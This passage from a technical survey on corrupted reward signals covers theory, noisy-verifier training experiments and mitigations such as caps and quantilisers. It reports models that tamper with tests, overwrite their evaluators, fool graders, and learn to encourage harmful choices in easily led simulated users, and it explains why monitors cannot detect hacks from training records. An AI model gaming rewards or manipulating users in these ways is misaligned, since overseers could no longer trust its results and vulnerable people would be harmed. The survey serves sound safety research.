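For an agent that turns questions into database queries, the measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and v = 0.90. Without feedback, 28% of the trusted memories would be wrong. But an agent that relies on such memories fails 43% of its tasks instead of 32%, so 39% of its new entries are wrong. Repeating the calculation raises the share of wrong entries to about 43%, then 44%, until it settles at 45%. The actual share in the agent's memory was 42%.

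In this model, contamination grows even though the grader's error rates stay constant and its J is positive (0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14), because the agent produces more wrong solutions for the grader to pass. With the measured values, the contamination levels off, but that depends on κ, which describes how strongly wrong memories mislead the agent. If κ were 0.68 or more, an agent with only wrong memories would fail every task, and the model predicts that its memory would end up entirely wrong.

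This agent retrieved memories by how similar their questions were to the current one, regardless of their grades. It saw the stored grade next to each one, though, and Asadolahi and colleagues attribute the feedback to the extra trust the agent placed in memories with good grades. If grades also determined which memories the agent retrieved, it would retrieve wrong solutions with inflated grades more often too, and the two effects would multiply.

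### Environments that react to the policy

One branch of theory, performative reinforcement learning, does allow the data to depend on the learner. In this setting, using a policy changes the rewards and how situations follow one another, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The designer repeatedly retrains the policy on data from the latest version, hoping to reach a stable policy, one that is the best response to the environment it creates.

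*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adds Huber contamination to this setting. In every round, a share ε of the data may have false rewards and false next states. Wherever its calculations use rewards, the paper's robust method averages only the data points closest to the median. Its final distance from a stable policy grows with √ε. In a simulation on an 8 × 8 grid, where the reward for a cell fell as the policy visited it more, 1% contamination made ordinary retraining oscillate, and larger false rewards made the swings wider. The size of the false rewards had little effect on the robust method.

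The guarantee requires that a small change in policy cause only a proportionately small change in rewards and transitions, that every action remain possible in every situation, and that ε stay below one half. The policy changes the genuine reward but not the share of false data.

Tampering in the invented example does the reverse, because the mean observed reward of each action never changes while the share of false rewards rises from 1% to almost 100%. If ε is set equal to that share, √ε grows from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the requirement that ε stay below one half fails at about s = 34. Treating the false rewards as a real reaction by the environment would remove the contamination from the model, but the policy that always tampers would then count as stable, because no other action earns more than 1.

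## What the tampered signal alone cannot reveal

Without some further knowledge, an agent can't avoid these problems by recognising the false rewards in its own data and ignoring them. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for agents in general, and Moya and colleagues proved it in 2026 for language models that learn from a verifier. Both proofs use Kearns and Li's method of constructing situations that produce exactly the same data but call for different behaviour.

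### The same observations in a mirrored world

Everitt and colleagues define a corrupt reward Markov decision process. It is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and two additional functions. The true reward function gives each state s a reward between 0 and 1. The corruption function C_s turns the true reward of state s into the observed one:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s).

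A state can include what the agent has already done, so "the test file now contains an edit" can be a state. The agent sees its state and the observed reward. It doesn't know the true reward function or the corruption function, only a class of possible worlds. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest regret across the worlds in that class.

By the paper's no-free-lunch theorem, if the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

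1. Take any world and build its mirror image. Replace each true reward r by 1 − r, and each corruption function C_s(x) by C_s(1 − x). The class contains every such function, so the mirrored world belongs to it as well.
2. The observed reward in the mirrored world is C_s(1 − (1 − r)) = C_s(r), the same as in the original. The agent therefore has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves in the same way.
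3. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If it collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy could collect in the original, and m the lowest. The policy that collects m in the original is the best one in the mirror, where it collects t − m.
5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.
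6. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the house robot can stay in the kitchen, where it observes a reward of 0, or in the shower, where it observes 1. These observations are both right in one world and both wrong in a second, where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower loses 1 − p per step in the first world and p in the second. The smallest loss it can guarantee is ½ per step, by splitting its time evenly. More experience doesn't help, because the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds.

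The agent that tampers once in a hundred attempts also has a mirrored world, in which an honest attempt has a mean true reward of 0.1, while lazy attempts and tampering are both worth 1. The agent's 280 rewards are all consistent with this world, though no designer would take it seriously. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward. They use it as a reason to state assumptions about the corruption exactly.

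### Two corrupt states are enough

Their own assumptions favor the agent. Some states are safe, meaning their observed rewards are always right, and at most q of the remaining states, called risky, are corrupt. The agent can also move from any state to any other and stay in any state, and high rewards are common. Specifically, for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of ½ or more.

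A limit on the number of corrupt states can rule out the mirrored world. If all rewards are 0 or 1, each state is corrupt in exactly one of the two worlds, so a limit below half of the states rules out at least one of those worlds. In the kitchen and shower example, if at most one of the two observations is wrong, the only world ruled out is the one where the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. The robot still can't tell which of the other three combinations is true, but the shower is at least as good as the kitchen in all of them, so the robot can choose the shower without regret.

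With more states, this protection fails. Suppose ten risky states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of them are corrupt. An agent that maximizes observed reward settles in the state that shows 1.0. In one possible world, that state's true reward is 0.1, the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1, and the other eight are as they appear. The true rewards are the same ten numbers in a different order, so the environment is still easy. The agent gets 0.1 per step instead of 1, an average regret of 0.9. In general, with n risky states, Everitt and colleagues prove an average regret of 1 − 1/n, so with 100 states, corrupting 2% of them can make the agent lose 99% of the attainable reward.

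They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 cells. Four cells had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt cell had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of less than 0.01.

A Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence also has a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n. It starts with a probability for each possible world, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximizes expected true reward. In the example with ten states, it might decide that an observed reward of 1.0 is probably corrupted and settle in the state that shows 0.9. But the class also contains a world where that state has a true reward of 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Once the agent has visited every state, it learns nothing new from further visits. It then has to treat some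 observed value as the best sign of a high true reward, and for almost any starting probabilities there is a world where that sign is wrong.

This result concerns the worst world in the class. No agent does better than the Bayesian agent on average when the worlds are weighted by that agent's starting probabilities. If a designer knows that showers short-circuit sensors and builds this into those probabilities, the agent will stay out of the shower. But that protection comes from the designer's knowledge, which the agent could not have learned from its rewards. The paper's remedy for agents without such knowledge is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among many states with high observed rewards, so that a few corrupt states do limited harm.

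### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues assume a narrower kind of corruption, in which a fixed verifier accepts every correct answer, so any answer it rejects must be wrong. This assumption excludes the mirrored world in which lazy attempts are best, but it still allows any division of the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks.

For the tampering agent's first 1,000 tasks, three of these possibilities are:

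| | 270 accepted honest attempts | 10 accepted acts of tampering | 720 rejected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual case | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| No hacks | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Exchanged | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

The training record contains every prompt, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. It is the same in all three cases. If a training run for each case starts with the same model and uses the same random numbers, each run draws the same first prompt and produces the same answer. The verifier gives the same reward, so the update is the same, and so is every later step.

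So no monitor can reliably detect hacks from the record. Whatever rule it uses, it raises the alarm as often in the case without hacks as in the actual case, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

A monitor also cannot reliably tell which answers are hacks, even if it is told that some are. The actual and exchanged cases both contain hacks, but each accepted answer is a hack in exactly one of them. The monitor makes the same guess about an answer in both cases, so the guess is right in one and wrong in the other. Its two error probabilities therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.

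Moya and colleagues consider any correction to the training updates that depends only on the record, and require it to make hacks less probable without making correct answers less probable. Even without having to identify hacks, no such correction can meet this requirement in both the actual and exchanged cases. The correction is the same in both, but it would have to make the accepted acts of tampering rarer in the actual case and not in the exchanged case, where those same answers are correct. The same limit applies to penalties for moving away from a reference policy, which depend only on the two policies and not on which answers are correct.

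In one of the paper's experiments, the record would have looked excellent. A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

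Anyone who knew the replacement rules could have found the problem by checking a few complete answers. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern guarantees that hold for every possible division of the accepted answers. The proofs treat the text of an answer as unrelated to whether it is correct. Moya and colleagues point out that knowing what a task requires can rule out some divisions, and that a monitor may then succeed. For example, a monitor that flags edited test files relies on the knowledge that editing a test does not solve the problem.

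### Which knowledge breaks the symmetry

Ordinary label noise can also make two opposite rules produce the same data. If each label follows a rule but flips with probability 0.2, the data look exactly as if the labels followed the opposite rule and flipped with probability 0.8. Angluin and Laird avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the error rate is below one half. This assumption is enough because the rate is the same for every example.

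With tampering, knowing that a verifier's Youden's index J is positive is not enough to distinguish the actual case from the exchanged one, because J is well above zero in both. In the actual case, J is 0.99. In the exchanged case, the verifier accepts all ten correct answers and 270 of the 990 wrong ones, so J is 0.73.

Knowing that the verifier accepts every correct answer doesn't help much either. In the invented example, it implies that lazy attempts are worthless, but the true reward could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 for an honest attempt and from 0 to 1 for tampering. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret makes an honest attempt in 47% of tasks and tampers in the rest. Its worst-case regret is 0.47 per task. Without any knowledge, the worst-case regret is at least 0.5 by the no-free-lunch theorem.

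If the error rate can differ from one example to the next, collecting more labels for each example can help. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that a single noisy label per example is not enough to determine the true labels. With C classes, each example needs at least 2C − 1 labels, so a yes-or-no question needs at least three. Even then, the class names could be swapped, and a further constraint is needed to rule this out. The labels must also have independent errors. Running the same test three times on the same output would not produce independent errors, because an edited test passes every time.

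When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for the closely related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. The second explanation reverses both the preference and the way of choosing, which takes only a few extra symbols in a computer program. The two explanations are therefore about equally simple when measured by the length of the shortest program that expresses each. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one can always invent a language that makes a particular explanation very short.

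The mirrored world of the no-free-lunch theorem also takes only a few extra symbols to describe, because it subtracts each true reward from 1 and undoes this in the corruption function. A preference for simplicity may therefore favour one world over the other by some fixed factor, but more data will not increase that factor. The preference can even favour the wrong explanation. The simplest explanation of the observed rewards is often that none of them are false, in which case tampering is the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann find the same for human behaviour, where one of the simplest explanations is that people always do exactly what they want. They conclude that the missing information must come from assumptions about people's values or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply.

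More specific knowledge can remove the ambiguity completely. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the designer can say how far apart any two states are, and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance. They also assume that corrupt states violate this limit more than any others do. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the limit and removes them, worst first, until the remaining states all satisfy it. Under these assumptions, the algorithm finds every corrupt state from observed rewards alone. If some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, the agent can then learn to behave optimally.

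In one test, the true reward on a 5 × 5 grid rose from 6 to 10 towards a goal, but two corners with a true reward of 6 showed 11. The cells next to these corners showed 6 or 7, so the sudden jump made the false rewards detectable. A standard learner went to a corner and collected a true reward of 48 out of a possible 64. A learner using the algorithm collected the full 64, but took about 1.8 times as many episodes as one that saw the true rewards.

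This works only if the distances are right. Suppose an agent submits the same wrong answer twice, once with the test intact and once with the test edited, and the observed rewards are 0 and 1. To recognise the 1 as false, the algorithm needs a distance of less than 1 between the two outcomes, and a designer who supplies that distance already knows that editing the test adds little or no value. The assumption suits exact tasks even less well, because their true rewards can differ sharply between similar answers. In the digit experiment, one wrong digit makes an otherwise correct answer incorrect.

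### The threshold of one half

In robust statistics, the ambiguity grows gradually with the contamination rate. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) notes that under Huber contamination at rate η, an adversary can make two distributions produce the same data if their total variation distance is at most η/(1 − η). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event, so it is never more than 1.

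For the customs official's bags, contamination can hide a difference of almost 1.4 kg between two possible averages at a rate of 10%, and about 9.7 kg at 40%. At one half, η/(1 − η) reaches 1, so no two averages are far enough apart to be distinguished. If half of the records centred on 15 kg and half on 50 kg, either half could be the genuine one. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, therefore define their contamination model only for rates below one half.

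The limit of half the states that ruled out mirrored worlds protects the agent much less than the similar 50% limit on contamination protects the official. The official's estimate improves steadily as contamination falls from 50% towards zero, but an agent can lose nearly all the true reward it could have earned when only 2% of its states are corrupt, because it can spend all its time in one of them. When the agent tampers with its reward signal, the resulting data exceed the 50% threshold from the start, because every reward in them is false.

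When more than half the data is corrupted, statisticians settle for a short list of candidate answers that includes the right one. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) explains that if only a share α of the data is genuine, an adversary can create about 1/α clusters that look equally real, so the list needs an entry for each. If a third of the data is genuine, there are three candidates, and choosing among them requires other knowledge. The actual and exchanged cases in the table form such a list. Auditing one accepted act of tampering would be enough to choose between them, provided one also knows that all such acts are alike.

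## Training experiments with random and with triggerable reward errors

To measure how false rewards affect a model, researchers need to know the true ones, which they cannot get from the training record. They therefore choose tasks they can check exactly, such as arithmetic, and deliberately corrupt the checker's rewards. They train the model on the corrupted rewards and use the uncorrupted ones to measure its real progress.

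Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Rad and colleagues analysed. It is a standard way to train language models on mathematics, where a verifier compares answers with a reference solution, and on programming, where the verifier runs tests. Training compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the answers get the same reward.

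### Random errors

Models can learn from very noisy verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who trained the model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. Its score on MATH-500, a standard problem set, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for training without errors. When the rewards for half the questions were flipped, the model learned nothing, as the theory predicts, because Youden's index J is then zero.

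Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. Each program's reward depended on how many of three tests it passed. In the main experiment, each group of answers to the same problem had a fixed probability of having all its test results flipped. On 90 other problems, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score without flips (0.890) at flip probabilities of up to 20%. It was about two points lower at 30% and fell sharply from 40%. Because there were only a few runs per setting, the real loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points. The paper doesn't claim a general threshold.

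Flipping the rewards for a whole group of answers reverses every comparison within it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, the same factor as for random label noise. Flipping the rewards for answers one at a time does more harm, because it scrambles the ranking within the group. The best score was 0.900 with no errors. At an error rate of 10%, it was 0.891 with whole groups flipped, 0.864 with single answers flipped and 0.854 with single test results flipped. The last two settings had only two runs each.

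Two patterns of reward error can have the same false positive and false negative rates but produce different updates. Suppose both rates are 20%. If each group has a 20% chance of having all its rewards reversed, 80% of groups push the model in the right direction and 20% in the opposite one. Now suppose the rewards for all the correct answers in a group have a 20% chance of being reversed together, and those for all the wrong answers have a separate, independent 20% chance. Then 64% of groups push the model the right way, 4% push it the wrong way, and 32% have no effect because every answer gets the same reward. The average update is the same in both cases, since 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.64 − 0.04, but individual updates vary less in the second.

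In theory, noise that leaves J positive only slows learning, but a real training run has to stop. According to the survey, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks, and it scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Some models tolerate much less noise. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of this loss came from their training set-up, which lacked clipping, a common limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. Noise can also damage abilities that training was not meant to change. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B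 with a noisy verifier, its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones on a single task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Before training, the models got about one answer in five right. The researchers then trained them for 500 steps, each using four answers to each of 64 new problems. The rewards came from an exact verifier to which the researchers had added one kind of error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 500 further problems.

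| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
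| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but eventually reaches a similar level, though for OLMo the random errors left a clear gap after 500 steps. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops well short of the clean result, while in a collapse it falls.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could avoid them while still answering correctly. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected everything written in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic.

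When the verifier produced false positives, the models learned to give the wrong answers it accepted. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so training stalled while the models' answers were often only approximately right.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the models learned more than the words themselves. Models trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the problem as usual. Models trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a Python program and made up its output. Few answers contained "python" at the start of training, so the verifier's initial error rate was low and did not predict the collapse. The results were qualitatively the same across three repetitions and in a larger model, OLMo3-32B.

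Training with a verifier that makes fewer errors can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. One-sided errors probably teach a model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides leave the right answer in the middle of the accepted range.

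### Which triggers take hold

Two measurements of the untrained model went a long way towards predicting the outcome. One is the trigger's initial frequency, the share of answers that contain it. The other is its conditional advantage,

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain the trigger t,

where A*(y) is the true reward of y minus the average for its problem, divided by the standard deviation. If two of four answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer has an A* of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that occurs in both correct answers and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +1/3, and a phrase that occurs only in a wrong answer has −1.

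Egashira and colleagues tested this with 51 training runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of answers before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated its instructions without answering |
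| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Solved the sum, using the phrase for each addition |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solved the sum without the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Solved the sum, using the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread together with correct answers. Once most answers contained such a phrase, the verifier accepted nearly every answer and progress stopped. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but the first was about twice as common, which was often enough for the false rewards to reinforce it. The second disappeared because correct answers without it spread faster.

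This agrees with the analysis by Moya and colleagues, in which rare hacks at first become rarer under plain gradient ascent. Their analysis also implies that hacks can return later, and runs of at most 300 steps might miss this. Gupta and Joshi describe such a return in work by Wu and Tang, whose models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. The models' first attempts failed and they mostly stopped trying, but later attempts succeeded, most readily where legitimate solutions received little reward. One of the models, Phi-4-mini, ended up hacking in 99.9% of cases and solving 1.2% of its programming problems.

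A model cannot exploit a trigger that it never produces. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were exact. Other triggers are hard to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted wrong answers of a certain length, its false positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and usually the only effect was slower training.

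The effect of the trigger also depends on how often it is rewarded. When "python" was accepted 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it. Partial credit for tampering had a similar effect in the invented example. A model whose honest answers succeed more than half the time gets less reward from an exploit that works only half the time.

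### Rare errors that a model can recognise

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that a model can learn to exploit an error that affects very few of its conversations. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users who discussed personal problems with it. Most users approved of sound advice, but the "gameable" ones approved when the model encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Their background descriptions hinted that they were easily led. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

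The corruption rate in this experiment is capped because the model can't make other users gameable. A bound on average harm could therefore hold throughout training while all of the harm falls on the 2% of users least able to resist it.

Later experiments examined which errors models discover and how long it takes them. According to Gupta and Joshi, Wang and colleagues planted eight biases in a model that graded written answers. The models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. In a study by Yixin Liu and colleagues, models trained against graders that reason before they score learned to produce outputs that also fooled the separate grader meant to measure true quality. Experiments that rely on a separate grader to measure quality can therefore miss exploitation.

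### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty with a task where even the quality of an explanation can be computed exactly. The model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can work out every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true reward is high if the model cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

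The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of seven flawed verifiers and also scored every explanation with the exact verifier. Before training, they measured each flawed verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. The model started with a true reward of 0.731. The table shows five of the seven flaws, with two values where there were two runs.

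| Verifier | Selection error | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the reasons are sufficient, ignores superfluous ones | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing reasons only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

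The model padded its explanations to exploit both verifiers that ignored superfluous reasons. In one run, it came to cite seven or eight features when about three were enough to determine the decision. The flawed verifier gave its explanations a score of 0.940, but their true reward was 0.667.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned the full reward, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The remaining two flawed verifiers did little harm. One used an outdated version of the access rules, and the other was a language model that read the explanations. Both gave some wrong scores but usually ranked the explanations correctly.

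Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple relation to these runs:

loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that taught the model something.

They estimated β at 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which on average score explanations too high, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. Optimistic verifiers therefore did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. Their total damage was no greater here, however. Misreading features with probability 0.15 lowered true reward by about 0.2, as did ignoring superfluous reasons. But 0.15 is a high level of noise, because a verifier with ten features to read misreads at least one of them in about 80% of explanations.

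The size of the damage did not replicate either. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the verifier that ignored superfluous reasons lowered performance by between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Performance was lower in all ten runs, and in seven the drop was more than twice its standard error. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than any estimate of its size. Still, developers can measure selection error before training, and it measures the right property of a verifier, since training depends on which answers score higher than others.

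### An action that refills the reward

In these experiments the model gets false rewards through what it writes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) instead gave an agent in a small grid world an action that changes the reward mechanism directly. The agent has to fetch a key and open a door to reach its goal. Because it rarely succeeds by accident, it also earns smaller rewards for satisfying four artificial "needs": to see something new, pick something up, put something down, and open or close something. Metoyer had set the strength of each need using an automated search for the values that helped agents learn best.

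With these extra rewards, the agent learned the task in all 20 training runs. Metoyer then added a free action that satisfied all four needs at once, and only 4 of 20 runs succeeded. On average, these agents did worse than agents that received no extra rewards.

Late in training, the agents chose the new action in 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected from an agent that picks at random among seven actions. The total they earned from their needs hardly changed, at 0.637 per attempt instead of 0.592. But three of the four needs never return within an attempt, so after one use of the action, picking up the key or opening the door earned nothing extra. A small amount of false reward was enough to remove the guidance the agents depended on. The search for good rewards could not have prevented this, because the action didn't exist during the search.

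### Wrong answers that the model already gives

An answer key can also contain mistakes, and a model is most likely to learn the ones it would make anyway. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to some training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as they did with a clean key. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but results got worse from 50% onwards for Llama models in the same subjects and for Qwen models on less familiar puzzles about graphs.

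The Llama model earned almost the same training reward in mathematics no matter how many answers were wrong. This suggests that it was memorising the answer key, and its written reasoning often failed to support even its correct answers. When Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model further on mathematical text and worked solutions before reinforcement learning, it improved even with 70% of the answers wrong. How much corruption a model tolerates therefore depends partly on what it learned beforehand.

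Zhu and Kang ran a similar experiment, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. Wrong answers taken from the model's own errors lowered the average score across five mathematics tests by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the answer key, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. After the noisy training, the model was also less likely to find the right answer in several attempts at a problem than it had been before training.

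The loss was surprisingly small compared with what the formula for random errors predicts. If every answer in the key is wrong, the verifier rejects all correct answers and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and the formula predicts collapse. The loss was probably smaller because each false answer is rewarded on only one problem. The model can memorise that answer, but it has no general habit to learn, such as writing "python", that is rewarded on every problem.

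### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues' title calls an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang's calls noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two papers are about different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues choose at random which rewards to flip, and choose again each time the model meets a problem, so the errors tend to cancel out. In Zhu and Kang's data, the same wrong answer stays in the key throughout training, and it is one the model already tends to give.

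Plesner and colleagues also report a case where an imperfect verifier was not good enough. They replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best score was 0.871, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the rewards from the verifier kept rising. They ran each setup only once and did not establish what the trained model was exploiting, if anything.

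Across the 58 studies in the survey, the structure of the errors determines the kind of outcome, and their rate determines its severity. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also make the final model worse when the training run is of limited length. False positives that a model can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it cannot trigger, such as mistakes in the answer key, gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage.

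Researchers still disagree about whether random false positives or random false negatives do more harm. False positives did more harm in the experiments by Rad and colleagues, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school mathematics problems that found the opposite. In the decimal sums, false negatives at a rate of 50% hurt OLMo more, while false positives hurt Qwen more. The answer may depend on the model and the task.

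A more serious reason for doubt is that 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 points it gained from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations are that the clipping of updates may reinforce habits the model already has, or that the model is simply strong. Whatever the explanation, good results on an old test with a Qwen model are weak evidence that a noisy verifier did no harm. The survey found no studies that trained agents on long tasks with a faulty verifier, although METR observed models tampering with their tests on such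 tasks.

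## Limiting how far the policy moves

In the invented example, tampering does little harm while it makes up 1% of attempts. The damage comes from training, which raises that share almost a hundredfold. Designers can try to prevent this by limiting how far training moves the policy from a reference policy, usually the one it started from. They can do this without knowing which rewards are false.

### A cap on every action

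The simplest limit is a cap on the density ratio, an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the cap is λ, a tampering share that starts at ε₀ can never exceed λε₀. This restores an assumption of the theorems about contaminated data, that the contamination rate has an upper bound that holds whatever the learner does.

Suppose λ is 3.3. Honest attempts can then rise from 30% to 99%, and tampering from 1% to 3.3%. An agent that maximizes observed reward within this limit tampers the full 3.3% of the time and makes honest attempts the other 96.7%. Its average true reward is 0.87, slightly above the peak of 0.84 from training with exponential weights, and further training doesn't reduce it.

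The cap also links the average error of a reward signal to the regret it causes. Without a cap, a small average error can lead to large regret. In the invented example, the average error at the start is only 0.01, but an agent that always tampers has a regret of 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a learned reward model can have the same problem even if it is accurate on average over the comparisons people made, because optimisation concentrates on outputs that the model overrates.

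With a cap of λ, an average error of e under the reference policy can grow to at most λe under any policy within the cap. Among these policies, the one with the highest observed reward then earns at most λe less true reward than the best one. In the example, λe is 0.033 and the actual shortfall is 0.021.

### Choosing at random among the best-looking options

A quantiliser is an agent that respects such a cap by design. It ranks the reference policy's actions by expected reward, keeps a top fraction, and chooses among those at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula in which the kept actions retain their relative probabilities, so keeping the top tenth makes each of them at most ten times as likely as under the reference policy. In the invented example, keeping the top 31% leaves tampering and honest attempts, and the agent tampers 3.2%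 of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is good.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of this for their corrupt reward processes, assuming that the agent can stay in any state and that high rewards are common. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Of the |S| states, q are corrupt.

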